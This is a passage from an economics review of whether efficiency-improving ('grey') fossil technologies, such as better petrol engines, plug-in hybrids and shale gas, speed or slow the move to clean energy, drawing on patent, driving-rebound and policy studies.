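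The fuel-price estimate for grey patents lies between the other two, as expected from the model, but it is too imprecise to show which effect is larger. The range within two standard errors is about −0.5 to 1.1, so higher fuel prices could have cut grey patenting substantially or raised it by as much as the estimate for clean patents. Even the clean estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, and it is not clearly larger than the grey one. The only firm result in the row is that higher fuel prices discouraged purely dirty research.

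Public research spending on energy-efficient transport has a significant effect only on grey patents, and the effect is small. Doubling the spending was associated with about 6 percent more of them. This is roughly what one would expect, because most of the money went to efficiency rather than to more radical clean technology. A government could therefore believe it was paying for the move away from petrol while it mainly paid for better petrol engines.

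The effect may not be general. Rozendaal and Vollebergh (2025), in *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies*, applied the same patent codes to the years from 2000 to 2016 and estimated an elasticity of −0.039 for grey patents. The standard error was 0.333, so this estimate does not rule out the earlier figure. Neither team knew which firms had received the money.

### Whether grey research leads to clean research

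Defenders of efficiency research can argue that engineers who learn to save fuel later move on to technologies that don't burn it. The lower rows of the table partly support this. Firms with twice the stock of past grey patents produced about 14 percent more clean patents and 9 percent fewer purely dirty ones. A larger stock of purely dirty patents was not linked to more clean patents, but it was linked to more grey ones. Firms might therefore move from dirty to grey and from grey to clean.

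Separating the groups also explains a surprising result in the main estimates, that firms with more past "dirty" patents produced more clean ones. Grey patents account for that link, and purely dirty patents contribute nothing to it.

The estimate linking grey patents to clean ones is tentative because it is significant only at the 10 percent level. The negative link with purely dirty patents is much more secure. Aghion and colleagues also warn that splitting the data into so many closely related measures made the estimates less precise.

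More importantly, grey patents could predict later clean ones without causing them. Suppose a new chief executive expects tougher climate policy and directs the engineers towards efficient engines at first and electric motors later. The firm's grey patents would then precede its clean ones, but pushing a different firm into grey research might not lead it to clean research. The estimates allow for lasting differences between firms, such as size or general inventiveness, but not for a change of strategy. A better test would look at firms that took up efficiency research for an outside reason. For example, it could compare firms that narrowly won a grant for such research with firms that narrowly missed it.

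Hybrids may also explain part of the link. They count as clean in these data, but they contain a petrol engine, so a firm that is good at making efficient engines has an advantage in building them. Such a firm would appear to have moved from grey to clean while still making cars that burn petrol.

Aghion and colleagues also measured how much grey research other firms had done in the countries where a firm's inventors worked. Firms exposed to more of this research produced more purely dirty patents, with an elasticity of 0.235 (standard error 0.102). The link with clean patents was of similar size but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Grey research could therefore lead the firm that does it away from conventional engines while helping other firms in the same countries improve theirs.

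Finally, past grey patents are most strongly associated with more grey patents. The elasticity is 0.418, more than twice their elasticity with clean patents. Even if efficiency research is a step towards clean technology, many firms keep doing it for a long time.

Citations are another way to look for such a route, because a patent has to cite the earlier inventions it builds on. Jee and Srivastav (2024), in *Knowledge spillovers between clean and dirty technologies*, traced citations among about six million American patents granted between 1976 and 2020, covering energy, industry and transport. Only 7.5 percent of clean patents cited a dirty patent directly. Another 65 percent led back to one through a chain of other patents, and 27 percent had no connection. In one chain, methods for controlling the fuel supply in combustion contributed to general controls for temperature and power, which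 then contributed to smart heating systems. The fuel-supply methods are closely related to the fuel-injection patents that count as grey in the car studies.

Knowledge about burning fuel can therefore be useful for clean technology, often outside the industry that produced it, contrary to the assumption in the canonical model of directed technical change. If that assumption is wrong, firms with a dirty past are less locked in than the model implies. But Jee and Srivastav concentrated on direct moves to clean technology and set aside, as controversial, the question of whether grey innovation is a stepping stone to it. Their finding means that research on efficient engines could lead to clean technology, but it doesn't show that such research is a good way to get there.

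### How labels change the findings

How patents are labelled affects the measured response to fuel prices more than most of the statistical choices do. The following figures all come from data Aghion and colleagues assembled.

| Patents grouped together | Elasticity with respect to fuel price |
|---|---|
| Electric, hybrid and hydrogen | 0.848 |
| Electric and hydrogen, with hybrids moved to grey | 0.565 |
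| Clean and grey together | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Grey alone | 0.282 |
| Purely dirty and grey together | −0.565 |
| Purely dirty alone | −0.832 |

Popp's study of 2002 and a study of the American car industry by Crabb and Johnson in 2010 both counted efficiency patents as clean. Crabb and Johnson estimated that the response of clean patenting to energy prices was about 0.4, less than half of the 0.97 in the main estimates by Aghion and colleagues. To see whether the definition could explain the gap, Aghion and colleagues recalculated their own figure with grey patents included:

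combined elasticity = 0.848 × clean share + 0.282 × grey share

The shares are the fractions of clean and grey patents in the combined total of the two groups. The result is 0.4 when about a fifth of the patents are clean and 0.6 when slightly more than half are. The estimates rose from 0.4 to 0.6 during the period because clean patents became more common relative to grey ones. The lower estimates match Crabb and Johnson's.

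This convincingly explains how two studies of the same industry could disagree, but it doesn't confirm either number, because the grey elasticity in the formula is so uncertain. The formula also does little to explain Popp's elasticity of 0.06, which is for power generation, an industry with different technologies and customers.

How grey patents are labelled also matters for policy. A finding that a carbon tax strongly encourages "clean" research has different implications if "clean" includes better petrol engines than if it means electric cars. Aghion and colleagues used their estimates to simulate when the world's stock of clean car patents would overtake the dirty stock, in which they included grey patents. With fuel prices fixed at their 2005 level, this happened well after 2030, and overtaking by 2020 required a permanent price rise of 40 percent. Counting grey patents as clean would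 have brought the date forward even if the inventions were the same.

Rozendaal and Vollebergh counted 16,627 clean and 19,392 dirty inventions in their later period, and 9,223 of the dirty ones were grey. Counting the grey inventions as clean would turn a small dirty lead into a clean lead of about two and a half to one.

#### Hybrids

Hybrids are hard to classify because they burn less petrol per kilometre than ordinary cars, as grey inventions do, but also need the batteries and motors that electric cars use. Aghion and colleagues counted hybrids as clean, and their main results held when they dropped hybrids from the data. When they reclassified hybrids as grey, the clean response to fuel prices fell to 0.565 and was no longer significant. The grey response fell by slightly more, to about zero or just below.

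Taking hybrids out of the clean group reduced that group's response to fuel prices, which would suggest that hybrid patenting responds strongly to them. But adding hybrids to the grey group also reduced that group's response, which would suggest that hybrid patenting responds weakly. Aghion and colleagues attribute both changes to a loss of statistical power and conclude that hybrids did not explain the advantage of clean over grey.

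Rozendaal and Vollebergh counted hybrids as clean but also examined them separately. They split the fuel price into tax and the price before tax. Hybrid patents fell steeply when the price before tax was higher, with an elasticity of −2.2. Purely dirty patents also fell, with an elasticity of −1.0, while electric and hydrogen patents showed no clear response. By this measure, hybrid patents responded more like dirty patents than like electric and hydrogen ones.

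An elasticity of −2.2 is suspiciously large, though, because it would mean that a 10 percent higher price cut hybrid patents by about a fifth, even though hybrids save their owners fuel. Rozendaal and Vollebergh point to the timing of policy instead. Rules in Japan and California encouraged hybrids early in the period, and later European and American targets pushed firms towards more radical designs. Prices before tax also moved similarly everywhere, so their effect is hard to estimate by comparing countries.

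#### Climate tags and overlapping labels

Alongside the ordinary classification codes, patent offices attach tags beginning with Y02 to technologies that help to limit climate change. The transport tags cover more efficient combustion engines as well as hybrid and electric vehicles, so a researcher who treats every tagged patent as clean will include grey patents. Popp, and later Crabb and Johnson, also included grey patents, but by other means.

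The tags can also help to isolate the grey patents. Aghion and colleagues chose their grey codes using the European Patent Office's work on its climate classification and advice from engineers in the car industry. The same fuel-injection patent can therefore be classed as climate technology in a study that relies on the tags and as a subtype of dirty technology in one that uses the car codes. Rozendaal and Vollebergh prefer the car codes, which they consider a much better match for the technologies they were studying than the Y02 scheme.

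Jee and Srivastav define grey technologies as energy-efficient versions of dirty ones, including efficient ways of making steel as well as efficient cars. This definition depends only on the machine, so an efficient furnace is grey even if nobody produces more steel because of it. The car model's definition also requires the technology to increase demand. In practice both definitions select similar patents, because patent codes do not record demand.

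Their data also contained 31,053 patents labelled both clean and dirty, which they left out of the main analysis. Most were for reducing pollution from carbon-intensive processes. Leaving them out makes sense for a study of radical change, but it removes many of the inventions whose effect on emissions is hardest to judge. Rozendaal and Vollebergh had 1,397 such inventions, mostly hybrids, and counted them as both clean and dirty.

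### Standards, competition and the return to efficiency

Fuel prices are only one way of encouraging efficient engines. Aghion and colleagues found no effect from emission rules, but their index measured limits on air pollutants, which an engine can meet without using less fuel. Rozendaal and Vollebergh looked at standards for fuel economy and carbon dioxide instead. They measured how demanding a standard was by the improvement it required each year:

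stringency = (current emissions − target)/(years until the target applies)

In 2009, for example, new cars in the European Union emitted 145.7 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre on average, and the Union set a target of 130 grams for 2015. Car makers therefore had to cut about 2.6 grams a year. The measure is zero when a target is voluntary or the average new car already meets it.

Stricter standards were associated with more patents for electric and hydrogen vehicles, with elasticities of 0.30 and 0.22. The elasticity for grey patents was 0.115 with a standard error of 0.065, so the evidence of an effect is weak. The elasticity for purely dirty patents was close to zero. Rozendaal and Vollebergh attribute about one eighth of the clean patents filed between 2001 and 2016 to standards. They found no sign that standards drew research away from petrol engines. This is understandable, since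 firms could meet every target announced in those years with petrol and diesel cars alone.

The effect of fuel prices on grey research was also unclear in this study. The estimated elasticity was 0.417 for the pre-tax fuel price, with a standard error of 0.477, and almost exactly zero for fuel tax. Two studies covering different periods and using different methods have therefore failed to show whether expensive fuel encourages or discourages work on efficient engines.

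Buyers' attitudes can also affect what firms research. Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues (2023), in *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices*, studied 7,060 firms in the car sector across 25 countries. In their theory, a firm facing tough competition develops greener products to avoid competing on price alone, which works only if customers care about their environmental footprint. They found that firms exposed to such customers did more clean research, especially where competition was strong. Plausible increases in both environmental concern and competition could encourage clean research as much as a large rise in fuel prices. These customers might also favour efficient petrol cars, particularly if they judge a car by its emissions per kilometre rather than its fuel.

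Firms also need to make money from efficient engines. *The economic benefits of early green innovation* (Agnelli, Costa and Dussaux, 2023), an OECD working paper, compared car makers' patents with their market shares in eight countries between 2005 and 2021. When fuel prices rose, firms that already had patents for efficient engines or for electric and hybrid vehicles gained market share. The gain came 8 to 15 years after a firm had built up its efficiency patents, compared with 7 to 8 years for electric and hybrid patents. It was larger and came sooner where fuel prices were more noticeable to buyers.

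This fits the model's prediction that buyers switch from less efficient petrol cars to more efficient ones when fuel becomes expensive. That shift gives car makers a commercial reason to do grey research even if total sales of petrol cars fall. Emissions fall if the new customers would otherwise have bought a less efficient petrol car and they drive about as much as before, but if they would otherwise have bought an electric car, the efficient engine may have kept them on petrol for another decade or more.

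## Fuel-efficient cars on the road

Car makers can use a more efficient engine to save fuel or to sell a faster and heavier car, and owners then decide how far to drive. The effect of an efficiency patent on emissions depends on both choices. American records cover several decades of both.

### Power and weight instead of fuel savings

Knittel (2011) reports in *Automobiles on Steroids* that between 1980 and 2004 the average horsepower of new American cars rose by 80 percent and their weight by about 12 percent, while fuel economy, in miles per gallon, rose by less than 6.5 percent. The fuel economy figure seems to combine cars with light trucks, which include pickups, vans and many SUVs. Fuel economy rose by 19.8 percent for cars alone and 15.7 percent for light trucks, but light trucks, which use more fuel, grew from about 20 to 51 percent of sales. Applying those growth rates and sales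 shares to the average models on offer in 1980 gives an overall gain of only about 6 percent.

Knittel wanted to know what the same technology could have done for fuel economy. He collected data on nearly every model sold between 1980 and 2006 and fitted an equation of the form

ln(fuel economy) = T + b₁ ln(weight) + b₂ ln(horsepower) + b₃ ln(torque) + other features

T has a different value for each year and measures how much further a vehicle goes on a gallon than a 1980 vehicle with the same weight, power and torque. The other features include diesel engines and manual gearboxes. Among cars, 10 percent less weight was associated with about 4 percent better fuel economy, and 10 percent less horsepower with a little under 3 percent.

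Knittel estimates that fuel economy could have risen by nearly 60 percent by 2006 if weight and power had stayed at their 1980 levels. It actually rose by 15 percent. Fuel burned per mile could have fallen by about 37 percent but fell by 13 percent.

More than half of the technical progress in cars came by 1990. In the early 1980s, fuel-economy standards were rising quickly and petrol was expensive. The standard for cars then stopped rising, and by 2004 petrol cost 30 percent less in real terms than in 1980. Engineers kept improving engines, though more slowly, and buyers got more power. The improvements included replacing carburettors with fuel injection, which Aghion and colleagues classed as a grey technology.

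The 60 percent figure is an engineering comparison, and Knittel says it does not predict what the market would have done. As incomes rose, buyers might have wanted faster cars even with 1980 engines, in which case the new technology kept fuel use from growing. Purchase records cannot show whether buyers chose faster cars because incomes rose or because engines improved, just as Jevons could not settle the question from the Scottish iron figures.

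*Unused power surge compromises U.S. road vehicles sustainability* (Perraut, Le Bihan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that private buyers' tastes matter a lot. The study reconstructed the total engine power of American vehicles over about a century and compared the energy they used each year with what they would have used running at full power all year. For cars, this ratio fell from 2.6 percent in 1920 to 0.4 percent in 2024. People drove for about an hour a day throughout, so the fall came from larger engines.

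The power of a car relative to its weight quadrupled over the century. For buses the ratio stayed constant, and for trucks it hardly changed over 40 years once the heavier trailers are included. Perraut and colleagues attribute the difference to who buys the vehicles and why. A haulage firm gains nothing from an engine larger than its loads require, while private buyers also pay for performance and status. They point out that in the United States total distance travelled has levelled off and engines have become more efficient, yet energy use has not fallen. Growing power would explain this, but so could changes in where and how people drive.

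Fuel economy has improved much faster since Knittel's period. The average new vehicle of model year 2024 reached a record 27.2 miles per gallon, 41 percent more than in 2004, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency, EPA (2026). The average includes electric cars, which account for part of the gain. *Light-Duty Vehicle Trends Since 1975 (Text Only)* reports that from 1975 to 2024 fuel economy rose 106 percent, horsepower 98 percent and weight 9 percent. The added power still uses a substantial amount of fuel. If Knittel's trade-offs for cars are a rough guide, today's vehicles would go about a quarter further on a gallon with the power and weight of 1975.

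### How much further people drive

Extra driving is a separate response from buying a more powerful car, and it is the only one that studies of driving rebound measure.

*Fuel Efficiency and Motor Vehicle Travel* (Small and Van Dender, 2005) uses data from US states between 1966 and 2001. Because people who drive a lot tend to choose efficient cars, the researchers estimated distance, car ownership and fuel efficiency jointly. They also allowed for lasting differences between states, such as how spread out their towns are. They modelled better efficiency as a lower fuel cost per mile, and estimated a rebound of 4.5 percent in the short run and 22.2 percent in the long run.

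Rebound shrank as Americans grew richer. At the incomes and fuel costs of 1997 to 2001, the estimates fall to 2.2 percent in the short run and 10.7 percent in the long run. As wages rise, the value of the driver's time makes up more of the cost of a trip, so cheaper fuel has less effect on how much people drive. Low petrol prices also reduced rebound. At the average fuel price for the whole period, the long-run estimate for 1997 to 2001 would be 15.3 percent, so rebound could grow again if fuel became expensive.

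Even at the average long-run estimate of 22 percent, rebound would reduce fuel savings less than added power and weight did. Extra driving would cut the 13 percent saving of 1980 to 2006 to about 10 percent. Without the added power and weight, the saving per mile could have been 37 percent.

Other studies give a wide range of results. Small and Van Dender describe two, each based on a survey from a single year, that estimated rebound at 4 and 87 percent. In such surveys, petrol prices vary mainly between states, which also differ in congestion and housing density, and these affect driving too. In *The rebound effect in road transport*, Dimitropoulos, Oueslati and Sintek (2018) combined 1,120 estimates from 74 studies and found an average rebound of about 10 to 12 percent in the short run and 26 to 29 percent in the long run. They also found that rebound has declined over time and is larger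 where incomes are lower, petrol is more expensive and the population is denser. These averages are therefore probably too high for the United States today and may be too low for poorer countries where car ownership is still growing.

Most of this research infers the effect of efficiency from the effect of fuel prices, on the assumption that drivers care only about the cost per kilometre. Two studies that tested efficiency directly cast doubt on that assumption. Greene's *Rebound 2007* found that American driving between 1966 and 2007 responded to the price of petrol, but found no direct response to fuel efficiency. Stapleton et al. (2015) estimated 108 models for Great Britain between 1970 and 2011, and those that used efficiency itself showed little long-run rebound. Drivers may notice the price at the pump more than a gradual improvement in their cars. But average efficiency changes slowly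 from year to year, which makes its effect hard to detect, so these results do not establish that rebound is zero.

#### A test with a cut-off

The 2009 American subsidy programme Cash for Clunkers created something close to an experiment. The government paid people to replace old cars with more efficient ones, but only if the old car was rated at 18 miles per gallon or less. West, Hoekstra and colleagues (2017), in *Vehicle miles (not) traveled*, compared Texan households on either side of this limit because they were otherwise much alike.

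The subsidy mostly brought purchases forward. By May 2010, 11 months after it began, households on both sides of the limit were equally likely to have bought a new vehicle. West and colleagues therefore studied the 126,147 households near the limit that bought one during those months. Eligible households chose vehicles with 3.0 to 3.6 percent better fuel economy. They did not drive more than the other households over the next two years, and they drove their new vehicles slightly less.

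However, the new vehicles were also about 150 to 175 pounds lighter, 11 to 15 horsepower less powerful and $1,600 to $2,200 cheaper. West and colleagues argue that the lower fuel cost per mile encouraged driving while the smaller, less powerful cars discouraged it, but they could not measure the two effects separately. A 10 percent rebound would also have been hard to detect, because it would have added only about 45 miles a year to a typical new vehicle, and households' annual mileage varies by thousands of miles.

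This is good evidence about policies that move people into smaller cars. It is less informative about grey innovation, because a better engine can cut fuel use without making the car smaller or weaker. Nothing then offsets the lower cost of driving, so the ordinary estimates of rebound are a better guide.

#### The figure in policy studies

American regulators long assumed a driving rebound of 10 percent when they assessed fuel-economy standards. In 2018 they doubled the figure to 20 percent in a proposal to weaken the standards. More rebound means more driving and more accidents, so the change made strict standards look more dangerous. A group of economists objected that the regulators had picked the estimates that suited them and ignored newer, more reliable ones. *Driving Reductions in Emissions* (2024), a study of Saudi Arabia, still used 10 percent for lack of local data, but suggested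 that it might be too high where petrol is so cheap.

The evidence best supports a long-run driving rebound of 10 to 20 percent in rich countries. Better fuel economy therefore delivers most of the expected cut in emissions, provided the improvement is in the cars people actually buy and drive.

### Plug-in hybrids

With a plug-in hybrid, the gap between a car's rating and its real emissions can be far larger than any driving rebound. The car has a petrol engine and a battery that its owner can charge from a socket. Its emissions depend on how often the owner does so, and the official test has to assume an answer. European testers run the car with a charged battery and again with an empty one, then combine the results:

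official emissions = U × emissions with a charged battery + (1 − U) × emissions with an empty battery

The utility factor, U, is the share of distance that the test assigns to driving on the charged battery. A longer electric range gives a higher U. Suppose a car emits no carbon dioxide with a charged battery and 170 grams per kilometre with an empty one. If U is 84 percent, the official figure is 27 grams per kilometre. If the owner drives 27 percent of the distance on electricity, the car emits 124 grams per kilometre.

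Those two percentages are close to the official and real averages that Transport & Environment, a group that campaigns for cleaner transport, reported in 2025 for European plug-in hybrids that went on the road in 2023. The real average comes from fuel meters that new cars in the European Union must carry. The average plug-in hybrid emitted about 135 grams per kilometre, nearly five times its official 28 grams. This was only about a fifth less than the average for petrol cars, including ordinary hybrids.

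The gap between official and real emissions has widened. In its first report on the meters, in 2024, the European Commission found that plug-in hybrids from 2021 emitted about 3.5 times their official value, or 139 grams per kilometre instead of 40, while petrol and diesel cars exceeded theirs by about 20 percent. The official figure for plug-in hybrids was almost a third lower than for the earlier set, but their real emissions had barely changed. Larger batteries automatically improve the official figure, but they reduce real emissions only if people charge them.

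Infrequent charging explains most of the gap. The engine also starts when a driver accelerates hard or the battery cannot supply enough power, even in electric mode. In 2025 the European Union began lowering the share of driving it assumes is electric for new models, and it scheduled a further cut from 2027. This brings the rating closer to actual emissions but doesn't change what existing cars emit.

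### How standards affect size, power and driving

A fuel-economy standard usually applies to the average of all the vehicles a maker sells. It gives the maker a reason to use engine improvements to save fuel instead of adding power. The clearest example is from 1975 to 1983, the only long interruption that Perraut and colleagues found in the growth of car power. New American regulations followed the oil shock, and makers first cut engine power and then redesigned cars to be lighter. Expensive petrol also encouraged these changes, so the standards were not the only cause.

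Knittel estimated how much power buyers would have to give up under later standards. At the average pace of progress, American carmakers could reach 35 miles per gallon by 2020 by reversing less than a quarter of the increase in weight and power since 1980. They would have to reverse about half of it to reach 35.5 by 2016, if the mix of cars and light trucks stayed the same.

Carmakers can also respond by changing which target applies to them. Light trucks had an easier standard than cars. The car standard rose considerably between 1978 and 1990, but buyers moved to light trucks, so the average requirement across all sales changed little after 1983.

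Today's American targets also depend on a vehicle's footprint, the area between its four wheels, and are easier for larger vehicles. Suppose the target is 50 miles per gallon for a footprint of 40 square feet and falls by 1 for each additional square foot. A 40-square-foot car that achieves 48 misses its target by 2. If the maker enlarges the footprint by 4 square feet and the car loses 2 miles per gallon, it meets its new target of 46 even though it burns more fuel than before.

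Footprint targets stop makers from meeting the standard just by selling smaller cars, and they require improvements from makers of large vehicles too. But West and colleagues note that targets of this kind weaken the incentive to downsize. The targets may therefore also remove the effect that seems to have held down driving in Texas. Fuel economy, horsepower, weight and footprint have all generally risen in recent years, according to EPA's *Highlights of the Automotive Trends Report*. One would expect this from footprint targets, although buyers' preference for SUVs would have made vehicles larger anyway.

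Averaging also means that one car's official figure affects what else a maker can sell. The European Union's target for 2025 to 2029 is about 94 grams per kilometre across all new cars. A maker with that target can offset a petrol car that emits 160 grams by selling a plug-in hybrid with an official figure of 28, because the two average 94. If the hybrid really emits 135 grams, the average is nearly 148, without counting the petrol car's own excess over its test result.

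### Current rules and the case for engine research

A 2023 European Union law requires emissions from new cars to fall 55 percent from 2021 levels by 2030 and to be zero from 2035. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the 2035 target with a 90 percent cut. Carmakers would compensate for the remaining emissions with low-carbon steel and renewable fuels, and could keep selling some plug-in hybrids and petrol cars. The change was still a proposal in April 2026, and the zero target stands unless the European Parliament and member governments agree to amend it.

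The United States has gone further. Congress reduced the fines for missing fuel-economy standards to zero in July 2025. In December 2025 the government proposed lowering the standard for model year 2031 from about 50 miles per gallon to about 34.5. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its limits on greenhouse gases from cars, and opponents sued. Without fines, carmakers have little regulatory reason to choose fuel economy over power, much as in the 1990s, when the standard for cars did not change.

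These changes make it more likely that petrol engines will stay on sale for longer, which strengthens the commercial case for improving them. The Advanced Propulsion Centre (APC UK), which helps fund vehicle research with money from the British government and the car industry, makes that case in its *Innovation Opportunities Report 2026* (2026). The Centre accepts that most British road transport is going electric and that UK law requires a growing share of zero-emission cars. But it expects construction and farm machinery and specialist vehicles to keep needing engines, and it expects a large export market in countries that are changing more slowly. It recommends work on cleaner combustion, turbochargers, fuel injection and exhaust treatment, and on engines that can use hydrogen or other low-carbon fuels. It warns that British expertise could decline or move abroad without a clear direction.

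APC UK says that engine research complements electrification rather than replacing it, but its method does not test this claim. Manufacturers, suppliers and academics proposed ideas in workshops, and the organisers scored each idea on its importance to British suppliers and on how easily firms could commercialise it. The report does not estimate how the research would affect total emissions. Its aims include a lower cost of ownership, which gives buyers a reason to keep choosing engines, and greater power density, which makes it easier to build the kind of car that Knittel described.

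Critics of such research worry that better engines prolong fossil fuel use by keeping buyers away from electric cars. If a new engine cuts fuel use per kilometre by 10 percent, emissions from petrol cars fall unless the distance people drive in them grows by more than about 11 percent. Driving rebound alone would add only 1 or 2 percent to that distance. But if, for every 100 buyers who would have chosen petrol anyway, the engine attracts 11 who would have bought an electric car, the emissions saving disappears. Emissions from charging electric cars raise that threshold somewhat.

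Nobody seems to have measured how many buyers a better engine draws away from electric cars. Studies of driving rebound measure how far people drive, not which type of car they would otherwise have bought. The patent evidence is worrying but indirect. Firms with more efficiency patents gained market share when fuel prices rose, and past grey research led mostly to more grey research.

The case for engine research is therefore weakest for ordinary cars in countries where electric models already compete. It is much stronger for heavy machinery that has no practical electric version, because a better engine there mostly replaces a worse one. If the firms that buy such machines behave like the truck and bus operators in the study by Perraut and colleagues, they also have little reason to pay for power they don't need, so more of the technical gain should go into saving fuel.

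## Shale gas as a cleaner fossil fuel

Economists have studied whether natural gas holds back clean power, much as a better petrol engine might keep buyers away from electric cars. Gas emits less than half as much carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour as coal. It became cheap in the United States because drillers learned to extract it from shale by drilling sideways through the rock and cracking it with pumped-in water, sand and chemicals, a method called fracking. *Innovation and Entrepreneurship in the Energy Sector* (Popp, Pless and colleagues, 2020) traces the breakthrough to Mitchell Energy, an independent gas company that found a better fracking treatment in 1997 after several unprofitable years. Gas overtook coal as the main fuel of American power plants in 2016.

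Shale gas is grey in the wider sense, because it lowers the carbon emitted per unit of energy but makes fossil energy cheaper. *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2024) argues that the shale gas boom reduced emissions at first but will raise them in the long run by drawing research away from clean power.

### Emissions in the short run

In their model, power companies generate electricity from coal, gas or clean sources, which include nuclear power as well as renewables. Cheaper gas replaces some coal, which lowers emissions per kilowatt-hour. It also makes electricity cheaper, so people use more of it. If gas extraction becomes 1 percent more productive, the percentage change in total emissions is about

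f × [ε(m − s) + s(λ + (1 − λ)w)]

Here f is fuel's share of the cost of gas power, m is gas's share of the power sector's emissions, and s is gas's share of the sector's revenue. The elasticity ε measures how easily one source of electricity replaces another, λ measures how easily electricity and other inputs replace each other, and w is electricity's share of national output. The part with ε is the effect of switching fuels, and the rest is the effect of extra use. Switching lowers emissions as long as gas has a smaller share of emissions than of revenue.

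In the study's data for 2006 to 2010, gas accounted for about 32 percent of revenue and about 16 percent of emissions. With ε at 1.86 and λ at 0.4, switching contributes about −0.30 to the bracket and extra use contributes about 0.13. Fuel made up 79 percent of the cost of gas power, so a 1 percent gain in extraction cut emissions by about 0.14 percent. Further gains have less effect because gas then causes a larger share of emissions.

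The boom halved the cost of gas relative to coal, and the study models it as a doubling of extraction productivity. In the model, this lowers emissions per unit of electricity by 11.5 percent but raises electricity use by 8 percent, so total emissions fall by only 4.5 percent. The extra use cancels about 60 percent of the potential cut. With other plausible elasticities, total emissions fall by 2.4 to 6.5 percent.

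The estimate for fuel switching has some outside support. Cullen and Mansur found that cheaper gas lowered emissions per unit of electricity by 10 percent between 2008 and 2012, although extrapolating from another study gives only 4 percent. The large increase in electricity use is less certain. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves say the actual fall in American emissions casts doubt on how much this effect matters.

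### Where the research went

In the model, researchers improve power plants, and their profit depends on power companies' spending on equipment. The model treats clean power as having no fuel costs, so all its revenue pays for equipment, while much of the revenue from coal and gas power pays for fuel. Calculated from the study's prices and quantities, equipment spending between 2006 and 2010 was about $323 billion for clean power and $218 billion for coal and gas, a ratio of about 1.5.

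Cheap gas lowers this ratio. Gas plants need fuel and equipment in fixed proportions, so cheaper fuel also increases sales of turbines and boilers. According to the model's demand equations, the boom almost doubles spending on gas plants and cuts spending on coal plants and on clean equipment by nearly a quarter each. The model predicts that the ratio of clean to fossil patents will fall from 1.52 to 1.08. The actual ratio fell from 1.47 in 2006–10 to 1.02 in 2011–15. The researchers had not fitted the model to these figures, so the match is evidence for the model.

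The number of clean patents also fell steeply, from 2,955 filed by American inventors in the United States in 2009 to 860 in 2016. The ratio of renewable to fossil patents dropped at about the same time in Canada, France and Germany. France and Germany do not produce shale gas, but their inventors sell to a world market that includes North America. Alternatively, something other than gas may have caused the decline everywhere.

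To isolate the effect of gas, Acemoglu and colleagues compared gas prices and patents in up to 32 countries from 1978 to 2016. When the gas price was 1 percent higher, the ratio of clean to fossil patents was about 0.25 percent higher two years later (standard error 0.10). At that rate, halving the price would reduce the ratio by about 16 percent, roughly half of its actual fall. The method could understate the effect, because comparing countries within the same year misses any response that inventors everywhere shared. The researchers call the result a correlation.

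Dugoua and Gerarden (2023) offer a stronger test in *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*. Gas was difficult to ship overseas, so for several years the boom made it cheap only in North America. They compared inventors by how much their firms depended on each region. When gas was 10 percent more expensive, inventors already working on clean power filed about 5 percent more clean patents a year later. Estimates that used only the price change from the shale boom were mostly similar, and higher for patents that other inventors cited often. At an elasticity of 0.5, halving the gas price would cut these inventors' clean patents by almost 30 percent, which is substantial but far smaller than the 71 percent drop in American filings.

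In the model, the number of scientists is fixed, so anyone who leaves clean research goes to fossil research. But only about 10 percent of real energy inventors worked on both clean and fossil technologies, and fossil patenting was fairly stable while clean patenting fell. Cheap gas seems to have discouraged clean research without moving many clean-energy inventors to gas turbines.

Popp and colleagues consider other causes of the decline, including changes in regulation, an investment bubble in clean technology and a shortage of easy improvements. New clean-energy companies also became rarer after about 2010. Competition from cheap Chinese solar panels is a weaker explanation, since American wind patents fell as well. Inventors may also have moved to related work. The patent count by Acemoglu and colleagues excludes electricity storage and grid technology, so an engineer who switched from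 solar cells to batteries would appear to have left clean research.

### When the long-run effect is larger

Whether the boom permanently changes the direction of research depends on how advanced clean technology is when the boom starts. If clean technology is far enough ahead, research still moves towards it, but more slowly. If it is far behind, research ends up focused on fossil fuels even without the boom. In between, the boom permanently shifts research from clean technology to fossil fuels, and emissions that would have fallen to zero keep growing. This is the study's "fossil-fuel trap".

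The trap also requires coal and gas extraction to keep improving fairly quickly. If extraction improves slowly, fossil fuel becomes more expensive and research eventually shifts to clean power. The boom then delays this shift, and long-run emissions are still higher.

In the model, the United States is in the trap under its policies from 2006 to 2020. It would have escaped after a delay if the subsidies in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 had become permanent. In both cases the boom begins to raise emissions in about 2023, and by 2100 they are 30 to 35 percent higher than without it. The increase is much smaller in absolute terms with the subsidies, because total emissions are then falling. Congress cut back much of this support in July 2025, so neither case describes current policy.

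An early saving of about 4.5 percent is small compared with decades of higher emissions, so the result depends heavily on how much weight future welfare is given. At the model's discount rate of 1 percent a year, the boom does as much harm as a permanent 1.5 percent cut in consumption, or 0.4 percent with permanent subsidies. The boom becomes beneficial if the discount rate is above 2 percent, or above 1.6 percent with the subsidies. It is also beneficial, by 0.1 percent, if Americans ignore climate damage in other countries.

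Easier switching between energy sources helps gas replace coal, but it also helps gas compete with clean power. When the elasticity of substitution (ε) is 2.2, emissions fall by 6.5 percent at first, but the eventual welfare loss is 2.5 percent. When ε is 1.5, emissions initially fall by 2.4 percent and the eventual welfare loss is 0.6 percent.

With a carbon tax and a large enough subsidy for clean research, the boom would make people better off instead of worse off. The best subsidy is about 70 percent without the boom, and about 25 percentage points higher during the boom's early decades. The boom hardly changes the best carbon tax.

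### Methane leaks

The model's main results count the carbon dioxide from power plants but not the methane that escapes from wells and pipelines. Methane is the main component of natural gas and a powerful greenhouse gas. A simple calculation shows how much leakage would cancel the advantage of gas over coal. A gas plant emits about 0.43 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, which comes from burning about 0.156 kilograms of methane. A coal plant emits about 1 kilogram. If a share L of the extracted gas leaks, and each kilogram of methane warms the planet as much as G kilograms of carbon dioxide, the two plants do equal harm when

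0.43 + 0.156 × G × L/(1 − L) = 1

Methane's global warming potential, G, falls from about 80 over 20 years to about 30 over 100 years because methane breaks down much faster than carbon dioxide. The break-even leakage rate is therefore about 4.4 percent over 20 years and about 11 percent over 100 years.

Published estimates vary because they include different effects. The 0.2 percent figure below includes the effect of sulphur dioxide from coal plants, which forms particles that reflect sunlight and offset some of the warming.

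| Estimate | Time horizon | Leakage at which gas matches coal |
|---|---|---|
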